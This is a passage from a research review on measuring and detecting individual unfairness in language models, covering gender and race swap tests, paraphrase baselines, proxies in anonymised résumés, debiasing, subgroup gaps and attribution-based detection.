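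| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9 | 8.8 |
| Re-encoded training data | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Changes to uncertain decisions | 9.3 | 8.8 |

In the bottom row, the gap nearly disappears because men do worse, while women's rate stays the same. If the prediction decided who got a loan, women would get no more loans than before. With another method, over 37% of the changed predictions worked against the method's aim, either giving a man the better outcome or taking it from a woman.

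Neither study tested language models or measured what happens when only a person's group changes. A decision can depend on the random seed without depending on group. Fine-tuning also uses random seeds and optimizes the same kinds of average, so accuracy and group gaps probably don't determine a debiased language model's individual decisions either. If so, they don't determine its IU.

### Cues that survive anonymisation

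The netball example depends on a proxy, and deleting names and pronouns does not remove proxies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much 18 language models could infer from anonymised résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They had a model write one résumé for each of 100 jobs advertised in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping work experience and qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

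The models they asked to guess the candidate's group were nearly always right. On the F1 scale, where 1 means no mistakes, they scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. To find out which details mattered, Tan and colleagues varied what the résumé contained and tested Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
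| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

For ethnicity, languages alone were enough to raise the score from 0.13 to about 0.97. Gender was harder to hide because several details each gave a partial clue, so deleting the most obvious one would have left the others.

The models' hiring decisions also differed between groups. When each model compared a résumé with a neutral version without the added details, Chinese men usually ranked highest of the eight groups and Indian candidates lowest. When the models scored each résumé separately, Malay women ranked lowest. The order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, although some of the details could be relevant to a job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, may suggest technical skill. When the stated language was the only difference,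 each of the four models most often chose the version that suggested a Chinese candidate, although no job advertisement required a particular language.

The scoring test also showed a small group gap alongside widespread unequal treatment. All versions of a résumé should have tied for the top score for their job. When the model was not asked for an explanation, the versions with added details got the top score about 30% of the time on average, but the best and worst groups differed by only 6 percentage points. This standard is strict, because a single point out of 100 breaks a tie. Scores also varied between versions for the same group, so ethnicity and gender do not account for all of the variation.

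Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, and real résumés may contain weaker clues. Their results measure how easily the models respond to such clues, not how often employers discriminate. Still, they show a limit of word-swap tests. An anonymised résumé has no names or pronouns to swap, so a test that relies on swapping them would give an individual unfairness (IU) of zero even if the model inferred the candidate's gender from hobbies and used it.

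Removing a group's direction from a model's vectors can leave traces in the same way. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that a well-known method for removing gender from word embeddings mostly hid the bias. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tested for the same problem in BERT and a smaller relative, ALBERT. They trained a simple classifier to tell the vectors of words such as "he" and "she" apart, then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer". If the vectors no longer carried gender stereotypes, the classifier should have been right half the time.

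After one debiasing method, the classifier could guess the stereotyped gender of such words from ALBERT's vectors almost as accurately as before, but with less confidence. A test that measures the strength of the association would show an improvement, but a model that makes decisions from these vectors can still treat the groups differently as long as it has enough information to tell them apart.

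Affine concept editing did better with one kind of proxy, removing most of the effect of a candidate's college affiliation, but the combined effect of many weak clues was not tested.

### From debiased embeddings to decisions

Fine-tuning can make a debiased model's decisions biased again, because a new classification head learns to use whatever predicts the labels. If the labels in the fine-tuning data are related to group, the head can use any group information that debiasing left behind.

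Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned their debiased models to predict people's professions from biographies and to detect toxic comments. None of the three debiasing methods significantly narrowed the gender gap in true positive rates on its own. One of them, Sent-debias, which removes gender information from the vector for a whole sentence, did significantly reduce the effect of swapping gender words on the model's predictions. The other two sometimes increased it. Deleting or swapping gender words in the fine-tuning data helped more and tended to improve both measures at once. The two measures were positively correlated overall, so closing the group gap and treating gender-swapped texts alike are compatible goals, although achieving one does not guarantee the other.

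Findings from other studies of fine-tuning differ on how much bias carries over from the pretrained model. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports preliminary evidence against the assumption that a model with little internal bias will also show little bias in its tasks. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in biased decisions to the fine-tuning data. But changing the associations in those data altered behaviour only occasionally, and only in models without pretraining, so cleaning the data may not reliably reduce bias either.

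By contrast, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a model debiased on one task stayed fairer when someone else fine-tuned it for another. The tasks included hate-speech detection and predicting professions from biographies. *Bias after Prompting* notes that researchers have blamed such conflicting results on incompatible measures, because one study may compare distances between vectors while another counts errors.

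*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* provides newer evidence that internal debiasing can help. The method trains a model to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. The researchers then fine-tuned three debiased models to classify people from descriptions based on tabular records. Group fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, though many improvements were small. In Llama 3.1 8B, debiasing reduced the stereotyped answer's share of the probability from 78% to 53%, but after fine-tuning on income data, the gap between men and women in positive predictions was 30.3 points, compared with 30.8 without debiasing. The researchers measured only group fairness, so the study provides no evidence about individual decisions.

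A model's original bias is more strongly linked to its later bias when the model is prompted than when it is fine-tuned. *Bias after Prompting* measured how strongly several models associated 40 occupations with men or women, first without task instructions and then with them. It averaged the absolute size of the bias for each occupation, so that a bias towards men in one job could not cancel a bias towards women in another. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94. This is plausible because prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them to fit new labels.

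Embedding tests and group gaps may also concern different people. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) distinguish how a model represents a group from how well it works for the group's members. They imagine a country whose people come from the north, east, west and south. Nobody uses the word for their own region, but southerners often use "northern" in complaints, so a sentiment classifier learns that "northern" is negative.

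If a developer removes this association, the model represents northerners more fairly but becomes less accurate for southerners, because the classifier can no longer recognise complaints that contain the word. In this example, that could affect up to a quarter of what southerners write. Northerners gain no accuracy, because they never use the word. Cabello and colleagues also found no correlation between the two kinds of measure across widely used language models. They measured accuracy gaps between groups of people who write the texts, whereas toxicity researchers usually compare groups mentioned in the texts, so this result does not apply directly to most of the group gaps in debiasing research.

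### Unfairness inside a group

Groups that look equal on average can contain subgroups that the model treats very differently. Kearns and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2018 and called it fairness gerrymandering. Suppose that a model accepts applicants at these rates, with equal numbers in each of the four subgroups:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50% | 10% | 30% |
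| White applicants | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | |

Audits by race and by gender each find no gap. Yet if the applicants are otherwise alike, changing only a person's race from "Black" to "white" lowers the chance of acceptance by 40 points for men and raises it by 40 points for women, so the average effect of the swap is also zero. The problem is visible only in the absolute size of the effects or in an audit of all four subgroups of race and gender.

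Language models showed a milder form of this pattern. In Tan and colleagues' direct comparisons, the models ranked résumés suggesting a man above those suggesting a woman for Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but below them for Indian and Malay candidates. Combining the four ethnic groups would make the effect of gender look smaller than it is within them.

Subgroups can also be defined by characteristics that the debiasing method did not address. Krco and colleagues divided the people in their income data into ten age bands and compared men and women within each. Across all ages, the less favoured sex received good outcomes at 90% or more of the other sex's rate under most of the debiased models. Among people under about 26, the figure was below 50% for nearly all the models. This evidence again comes from tabular data, but training a language model to equalise averages could also leave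 a large gap in a small subgroup, because so few people hardly affect the overall rates.

Checking every subgroup soon becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 4,000 comments would contain an average of about four comments per combination.

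## Does a changed output after a swap always mean unfairness?

A changed output after a swap doesn't always mean unfairness. A language model's answer may change because its output is sensitive to almost any change in wording, and sometimes a person's group is a good reason for a different answer. When researchers compared swaps with harmless rewording, many apparent effects of race and gender were no larger than those of the rewording, but some were larger. A decision that depends on trivial wording can still be unfair to the person, but it isn't necessarily discrimination.

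### Harmless rewording also changes answers

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest doubt about individual unfairness (IU). They gave two models 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions, each describing a patient, after removing questions in which the patient's gender mattered clinically. They swapped the gender words and counted how many answers changed. Then they reworded one sentence in each original question and counted again.

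| Model | Answers changed by the gender swap | Answers changed by rewording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

In the smaller model, swapping gender changed about one in seven diagnoses, but rewording changed nearly as many, and the difference could easily be chance. An auditor who tested only the swap would have attributed all of those changes to gender. In the larger model, the swap had a greater effect than rewording, by 1.4 percentage points.

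Yang and colleagues explain that no edit can change only a patient's gender. Replacing "male" with "female" also changes the wording, and the model may react to that. The measured effect therefore combines the reaction to gender with any reaction to the wording.

### The paraphrase baseline

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text:

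1. A program measures what share of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) the swap changed.
2. A language model, GPT-5.2, rewords the original without changing its meaning. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the same share.
3. If every attempt misses, the researchers normally keep the closest one that changes less than the swap did.
4. The model under test answers the original, the swapped copy and the paraphrase.

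In one example, a 28-year-old woman's arms hurt when she sneezes. The swap and the paraphrase each change one of the text's 58 tokens. The paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

The share of answers that change can depend on how much of the text is edited. In one experiment, increasing the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60% raised the share of changed answers to one medical question from 6% to 14%. A one-word swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase of half the text.

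The statistical test then works on one text at a time. Let $p_i$ be the original, $p_i'$ the swapped copy and $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and let $d$ measure how far the model's probabilities move between two versions. For each text, the researchers compute

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

and use a paired t-test to check whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some texts are borderline cases that almost any edit would tip. Such a text raises both distances, so much of its effect cancels out. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for $d$, but the absolute difference in IU would fit the same formula.

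They also checked that the test can detect a real effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, which the test detected easily. Making the patient one year older had almost no detectable effect on the answers to the same question.

### Few effects survived

Yang and colleagues applied the baseline to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier study had used these descriptions to argue that a patient's gender and writing style influence models more than they influence doctors. For each description, two Llama 3.1 models answered whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or a referral.

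The researchers tried four edits: swapping gender words, removing them, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With three questions, two models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved colourful language in the smaller model, so none of the 60 gender tests was significant.

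Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler check: asking the same question repeatedly to see how much the answer varied. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repetition alone, including two for the gender swap. In 12 of those 14, including both gender results, the change could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

Yang and colleagues then used DiscrimEval, the scenarios on which Tamkin and colleagues had tested Claude 2.0. The larger Llama model favoured Black people over the 60-year-old white man by an average of 1.00 in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons between groups exceeded the paraphrase baseline in either model. Yang and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the original result, which concerned a different model.

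The DiscrimEval result also doesn't show whether the model favours Black people, because the test compares only the size of the changes. Suppose describing someone as Black raises the log odds by 1 in every scenario, while rewording raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The test finds no difference because the changes are equally large, even though describing someone as Black always helps them and rewording helps only half the time.

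Rewording a prompt can also push answers in one direction, so a consistent shift after a swap does not by itself prove unfairness. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how likely GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, was to refuse patients pain treatment. Paraphrasing significantly shifted the average probability in all 28 comparisons, and in 18 after correction for the number of tests. An auditor therefore needs to compare the average signed shift after a swap with that after a paraphrase.

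Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may alter the meaning of a text, especially a medical one, where a small change of emphasis can suggest a different illness. When that happens, the baseline is too high and real effects are harder to detect. They also note that their medical datasets were small. A null result therefore means only that the researchers could not distinguish the swap from rewording, and gender or race may still have had an effect. Another limit they name is that the most sensitive measures need the model's probabilities, which some closed models do not provide and which mean little for long answers.

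### A bias that rarely changes the decision

The same approach did find gender bias in short biographies of professors and nurses. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to choose between the two professions and recorded the log odds of "professor". They swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies and fitted

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the log odds for the swapped biography minus the log odds for the paraphrase, $d_i$ is +1 when the swap changes the subject from a man to a woman and −1 when it does the reverse, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so changing a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about half a unit.

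A shift of half a unit in the log odds would lower a 50% chance to 38%. But the models were usually far more certain than that, and their log odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies. At a log odds of 15, the same shift leaves the probability of "professor" above 99.999%. The swap changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias is real, but it would matter mainly to people for whom the model's probability is already near 50%.

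Another control supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares adding "White" or "Black" to a prompt with adding "standing" in the same place. Averaged over five models, "Black" changed the F1 score by 0.102, "White" by 0.025, and "standing" by only −0.008, so inserting just any word does not explain the shifts for "Black" and "White".

### What this means for debiased models

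Yang and colleagues did not test any debiased models, and no other published study seems to have applied the paraphrase baseline to one. It is therefore unclear how much of the IU that remains after debiasing is a reaction to the group.

A BERT toxicity detector's average IU for race was 3.17 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.50 after counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). If changing an unrelated word also moved its scores by about three points, the 3.17 would be little evidence of a reaction to race in particular. The drop to 0.50 does not show whether the original reaction was specific to race, because CDA trains a model to ignore exchanges of group words whatever the reason it reacted to them. The missing experiment is easy to run, since it needs one paraphrase of each test comment, scored by the model before and after debiasing.

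General sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain some other results. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black candidates by 10 to 11 points. Random reactions to names would flip decisions in both directions, so they wouldn't give one group a large net advantage. The 63 résumés with changed decisions are harder to interpret, because rewording a sentence might also have changed some of those decisions.

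Tests of newer models suggest the average effect of a name can be very small. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent more than 40,000 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The profiles differed only in the name. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the racial gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in a ranking of four, a shift at least as large as any effect of race or gender.

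These are average effects, so opposite effects on different applicants could still cancel out. The prompts were also minimal, unlike those that produced the largest gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. And when four candidates had identical profiles, the models often identified the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did so 89% of the time when the researchers later asked what the request was for, compared with 2% for profiles of varying quality, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on the varied profiles.

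### Artificial sentences

Many swap tests insert group words into templates, and the choice of template can determine the result. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that, in one case, changing a template from active to passive voice moved a bias score from −0.114 to 0.175, reversing its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a set of questions about stereotypes in Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings of the prompt. The direction stayed the same, but in Bangla the wording determined whether Qwen3-8B was the most or the least biased of three models.

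A second problem is that writers rarely name some groups. English texts often describe someone as "a Black president" but seldom as "a white president", because writers in mostly white countries treat white as the default. Linguists call the named group "marked". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) suspect in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* that this distorts swap tests.

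The researchers trained models from several families to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then inserted the names of six racial groups into templates. One template was a neutral definition, "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." On many of the tests, the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than average, and they made a similar error for African Americans. The pattern also appeared when the researchers prompted models without training them.

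Kohankhaki and colleagues think the models make errors on the phrase "white cartoonist" because it is so rare in pretraining text. They doubt that the errors reflect hostility to white people. They did not test this directly, for example by measuring how rare each phrase is. The problem may be shrinking. Averaged over three datasets, the largest difference between groups in the rate of wrongly negative labels was 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2.0 for the newer Llama 3 8B.

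An ordinary paraphrase would not correct for this, because it keeps the original group word and adds no equally rare phrase. Kohankhaki and colleagues prefer tests that identify the group from other information, such as how writers describe themselves, instead of inserting a group word into the text.

### Arbitrary and discriminatory treatment

Suppose a model rejects a loan application but would have accepted it if one sentence had said "fairly" instead of "somewhat". A paraphrase baseline would count this as noise, but the applicant has still lost a loan. The decision is arbitrary because it depends on something irrelevant, but it is discriminatory only if the applicant's group affects it.

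A single swap often cannot tell these apart. In this invented example, an auditor writes each of three résumés in 20 harmless wordings with a man's name and 20 with a woman's name:

| Résumé | Accepted with a man's name | Accepted with a woman's name | Chance that one swap changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Second | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Third | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 58% |

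The last column assumes that a swap also changes the wording, so the two decisions are independent. The model discriminates against women on the first résumé, decides arbitrarily on the second, and does both on the third. With one swap per résumé, the second and third look almost the same.

An auditor can show that a decision is arbitrary without a swap, by finding several harmless versions of one text that get different decisions. Showing discrimination requires either a difference between groups that remains after averaging over many wordings, or a shift across many texts that is larger or more consistent than the shift from paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues mention systematically varying the wording as a standard approach in causal inference, but they chose the paraphrase baseline instead.

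Arbitrary decisions can also affect some groups more than others. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned toxicity detectors repeatedly, changing only the random seed. For about 30% of the texts, the decision depended on the seed. The models' decisions sometimes differed even on texts where all the human raters agreed, so the texts were not always ambiguous. Arbitrary decisions were more common for texts about LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. If decisions about a group's comments depend on chance more often, its members are harmed more, even if the errors favour neither side. Because the experiment did not vary the wording, it does not show how often rewording a comment would change the decision.

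Gomez and colleagues compare such a model to a judge who flips coins, and argue that it violates freedom of expression and fair procedure. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, however, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances, such as when many organisations use the same algorithm. An applicant whom one employer rejects for an arbitrary reason can try another, but if every employer uses the same model, they may all reject that person for the same arbitrary reason. Few companies supply the models that others build on, so this exception may apply to many uses of language models.

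### When the answer should change

A swap test also assumes that the group is irrelevant. Angelina Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research makes this assumption too readily. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. In one question of the first kind, a clothing store forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model must choose which item the store may refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is the baseball cap.

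Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half that the model answers correctly, and $W$ the number in the second half for which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware score of 0. A model that answers every question in the first half correctly, but also singles out a group in every question in the second half, has a DiffAware score of 1 and a CtxtAware score of 0.5.

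Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and DiscrimEval, where 1 is best, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. The researchers also tried four fairness instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, and these usually lowered DiffAware scores. After such an instruction, models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was.

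Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think the models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They asked models to decide whether the group should matter before answering. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. But models can also get the first step wrong, and correcting it did not always improve the final answer.

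Some of the answers are open to dispute. The legal questions are based on statutes and court cases, but others concern which groups deserve help to enter a profession, or which insult is worse. Angelina Wang and colleagues call these other questions normative and advise users to choose benchmarks whose values they share.

Toxicity detection raises the same difficulty. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), the researchers take the view that calling a Muslim person a terrorist does more harm than calling an atheist a terrorist, because it repeats a stereotype. A detector that reflected this difference in harm would score the two comments differently, and a swap test would count that as unfair. The researchers therefore have people check that each altered text reads fluently, keeps the original's label, and stays reasonably close to it in meaning.

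In medicine, ignoring a patient's sex can be dangerous. Doctors should consider an ectopic pregnancy when a woman has sudden abdominal pain, so a model that gave the same diagnoses after the patient was changed to a man would be wrong about one of the two patients. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing such questions, and Demir and colleagues avoided it by labelling whether the group should matter in each pair of prompts. Neither method tests whether a model distinguishes between patients when it should. An auditor can test this by comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions of a question, which requires knowing the correct answer to each.

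### Who decides which people are alike?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer whose model favours men. The employer adjusts the model, and a man then loses an interview to a woman with similar qualifications. The adjustment seems to have improved group fairness but reduced individual fairness.

Binns argues that the two measures do not rest on conflicting principles. What matters is why the groups differ in the first place. Suppose that applicants from a disadvantaged group score 100 points lower on a college entrance test because they had worse schools. A college could then treat a score of 1500 from that group as equal to 1600 from the other. This is still individual fairness, since it treats similar people similarly, but it measures similarity after correcting for disadvantage. Each belief about the cause has a matching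 measure of either kind:

| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare scores as they are | Equal calibration: a predicted 70% chance of success is right 70% of the time in each group |
| Unjust circumstances | Adjust scores for disadvantage, then compare | Equal acceptance rates |

Measures in the same row can agree, while measures from different rows tend to conflict. Swap tests belong in the top row because they take everything in the text except the group at face value. If the college added 100 points to the scores of applicants from the disadvantaged group, changing an applicant's group would change the score, and IU would be above zero. Someone who accepts the reason for the adjustment would not call this difference unfair.

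This argument can justify a deliberate, consistent adjustment, but not every case of high IU alongside a small group gap. A belief about the cause of group differences cannot justify a model raising some women's chances and lowering other women's for no reason anyone can give.

Someone still has to decide which differences count. Dwork and colleagues would often leave this to regulators, and Binns describes later proposals to learn similarity from data or from a panel that compares pairs of people. In a swap test, whoever chooses which words to exchange and which texts to exclude makes this decision. Binns adds that the organisation using a model may have no legitimate authority to make it, and that in some cases the only acceptable choice may be not to use a model.

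## Can unfair decisions be detected as they are made?

Many unfair decisions can be detected as they are made. When a model returns a score or a short verdict, its operator can measure individual unfairness (IU) directly by running the swapped copies of each text along with the original and comparing the outputs. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, can flag likely cases without any copies. But the estimates are rough, and the better methods save little or no time over running the copies when there are only two or three groups. The operator can also average the outputs for all the copies, so that the swapped words no longer affect the decision. Neither the swap test nor the averaging deals with proxies.

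### Running the swapped copies

The direct test takes four steps:

1. A program finds the sensitive words in the incoming text.
2. It writes one swapped copy for each other group.
3. The model scores the original and the copies.
4. The program flags the decision if the verdict changes or the scores differ by more than a set amount.

Running the model on one version of the input for each of $G$ groups takes $G$ calls instead of one. With several attributes, the group counts multiply, so the nine ages, three genders and five racial groups in DiscrimEval make 135 versions of each question. Changing one attribute at a time needs only 14 extra calls, but it misses effects that appear when two attributes change together. If the model samples its answers at random, each version also needs several runs, because the same text can get different answers.

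The test misses proxies and any group words not on the program's list. Long documents are also harder to test, because the program has to work out whom each word refers to. A reference letter might describe a female candidate and mention her male manager. If the program swaps every gendered word, it changes the gender of both people, and either change could affect the score.

A flag also doesn't show which of the two outputs is right. It doesn't prove discrimination either, because some verdicts would change after any rewording. Identifying those verdicts requires a paraphrase baseline.

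### Averaging the outputs

Instead of comparing the outputs, the operator can use their average as the score:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g} f\big(x^{(g)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(g)}$ is the version of the text that names group $g$. If the program produces the same set of versions from any starting version, all versions have the same average score, so swapping the group cannot change the result. Garg and colleagues' sentences about Muslims, Jews and Christians had toxicity scores of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.04. After averaging, all three would score 0.26, and a site that reviews everything above 0.4 would review none of them.

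Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, study this method for two groups. They show that each score moves by exactly half the difference between the two versions:

$$|f(x, a) - \bar f(x)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|f(x, a) - f(x, 1-a)|$$

where $a$ is the person's group, coded as 0 or 1. A model that already ignores the group is therefore left unchanged.

They tested averaging on tabular records, not text, with three datasets and three kinds of model. These are some of the results, where the gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions:

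| Data and model | Gap before (points) | Gap after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 18.7 | 11.6 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Income, random forest | 19.3 | 18.4 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 23.6 | 16.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Credit risk, logistic regression | 10.7 | 5.1 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

Accuracy fell by no more than about 0.6 points in any of the nine combinations. But much of the gap remained, because averaging removes only the effect of the group column. The model can still use education, capital gains and marital status, which are correlated with sex in the income data.

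Arévalo and Oliva also state that the gap in error rates after averaging is at most half the average swap effect, and they suggest using this limit as a fairness certificate. The limit cannot hold when there are proxies. For the invented hiring model that ignored names but marked down netball players, it would be zero, yet that model rejected more qualified women than qualified men.

Averaging also has practical limits. It needs a numerical score, so it can't combine two essays or two sets of medical advice. If a closed model returns only verdicts, an operator with two versions gets a tie whenever their verdicts differ, and has to break it by some other rule. Averaging also removes the effect of group membership where it should matter, as a patient's sex does in some diagnoses.

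### How attribution scores work

Attribution methods look for signs that the model relied on a sensitive word, without writing a copy for each group. Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants. The simplest to follow is occlusion:

1. The model scores the text, and the program notes the predicted class.
2. The program finds the sensitive words from a list.
3. It hides one of them behind a neutral filler, and the model scores the text again. The word's attribution score is the resulting drop in the probability of the predicted class.
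4. After doing this for every sensitive word, the program keeps the score with the largest absolute value. This is the text's reliance score.
5. The program flags texts whose reliance score is above a threshold.

Gradient methods replace the third step with calculus. A language model represents each word $j$ as a vector $e_j$, and a single backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the output changes with every one of these vectors. The score is the length of that gradient:

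$$a_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} \right\rVert_2$$

A high score means that a small change to the word's vector could change the output a lot.

Neither method measures quite the same thing as a swap. Occlusion compares a group word with no word, whereas IU compares it with another group's word. In this invented example, the numbers are probabilities of "non-toxic":

| How the model behaves | Original | One group word hidden | Other group | Occlusion score (size) | IU |
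|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to one group | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reacts equally to any group word | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reacts to one group, named twice in the text | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |

The second model triggers a false alarm. The third goes undetected because the model can still use one of the two words when the other is hidden, whereas a swap changes both.

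### How well the scores find individual unfairness

Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between reliance scores and IU. They calculated it separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. These are the results for race on Civil Comments:

| Attribution score | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, with its sign | 0.62 | 0.27 |
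| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean of the coordinates | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in IU, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. The mean of the gradient did badly because it depends on getting the direction of a word's influence right, while the gradient's length ignores direction.

The scores are better at separating predictions into a more unfair group and a less unfair group. When Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's race predictions by gradient length, the top half contained about 98% of the measured unfairness. The correlation between score and unfairness can still be low, because the score doesn't reliably show which predictions within the top half are the most unfair.

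Part of this success may come from the model's confidence. If $f$ is a probability that the model computes from a raw score $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = f(1-f)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j}$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. Gradients are therefore small for confident predictions regardless of the words in the input, and most swap effects are small too. None of the 16 variants used the model's confidence alone, so the study doesn't show how much the attribution adds beyond confidence.

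A developer cannot pick a good detector by checking whether its explanations are faithful, meaning that hiding the words it ranks highest changes the prediction. DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the network, was the most faithful for BERT, but its correlation with individual unfairness was only 0.40. The absolute value of occlusion had the highest correlation, although hiding its top-ranked words barely affected the predictions.

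Occlusion and gradient lengths also correlated with individual unfairness (IU) when two generative models judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men or women. The list of five pronouns worked almost as well for detection as the full list of gender words. The correlations were low mainly in models with little IU left, such as those trained with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

### Models trained to rely less on group words

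A developer who penalises attribution scores during training might produce a model that only looks fair, because the training lowers the same scores that a detector checks. Wang and colleagues repeated their detection test on BERT models trained with such penalties. Occlusion and most gradient lengths still tracked individual unfairness about as well as before. Attention weights became much less useful, especially when the penalty also used attention. Integrated gradients also lost accuracy when the penalty used gradients.

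These models learned to rely less on sensitive words. Nobody trained them to hide their reliance, but earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues shows that such training is possible. Hiding it from a swap test is harder because the test compares the actual outputs.

Reliance scores also failed as a way to choose between models. The researchers ranked ordinary and debiased models by their average reliance score on a validation set, and compared the ranking with the models' average IU on the test set. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring IU on the validation set. The researchers suspect that debiasing alters the attribution scores, which would make them hard to compare across models.

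### Can people or language models spot the bias?

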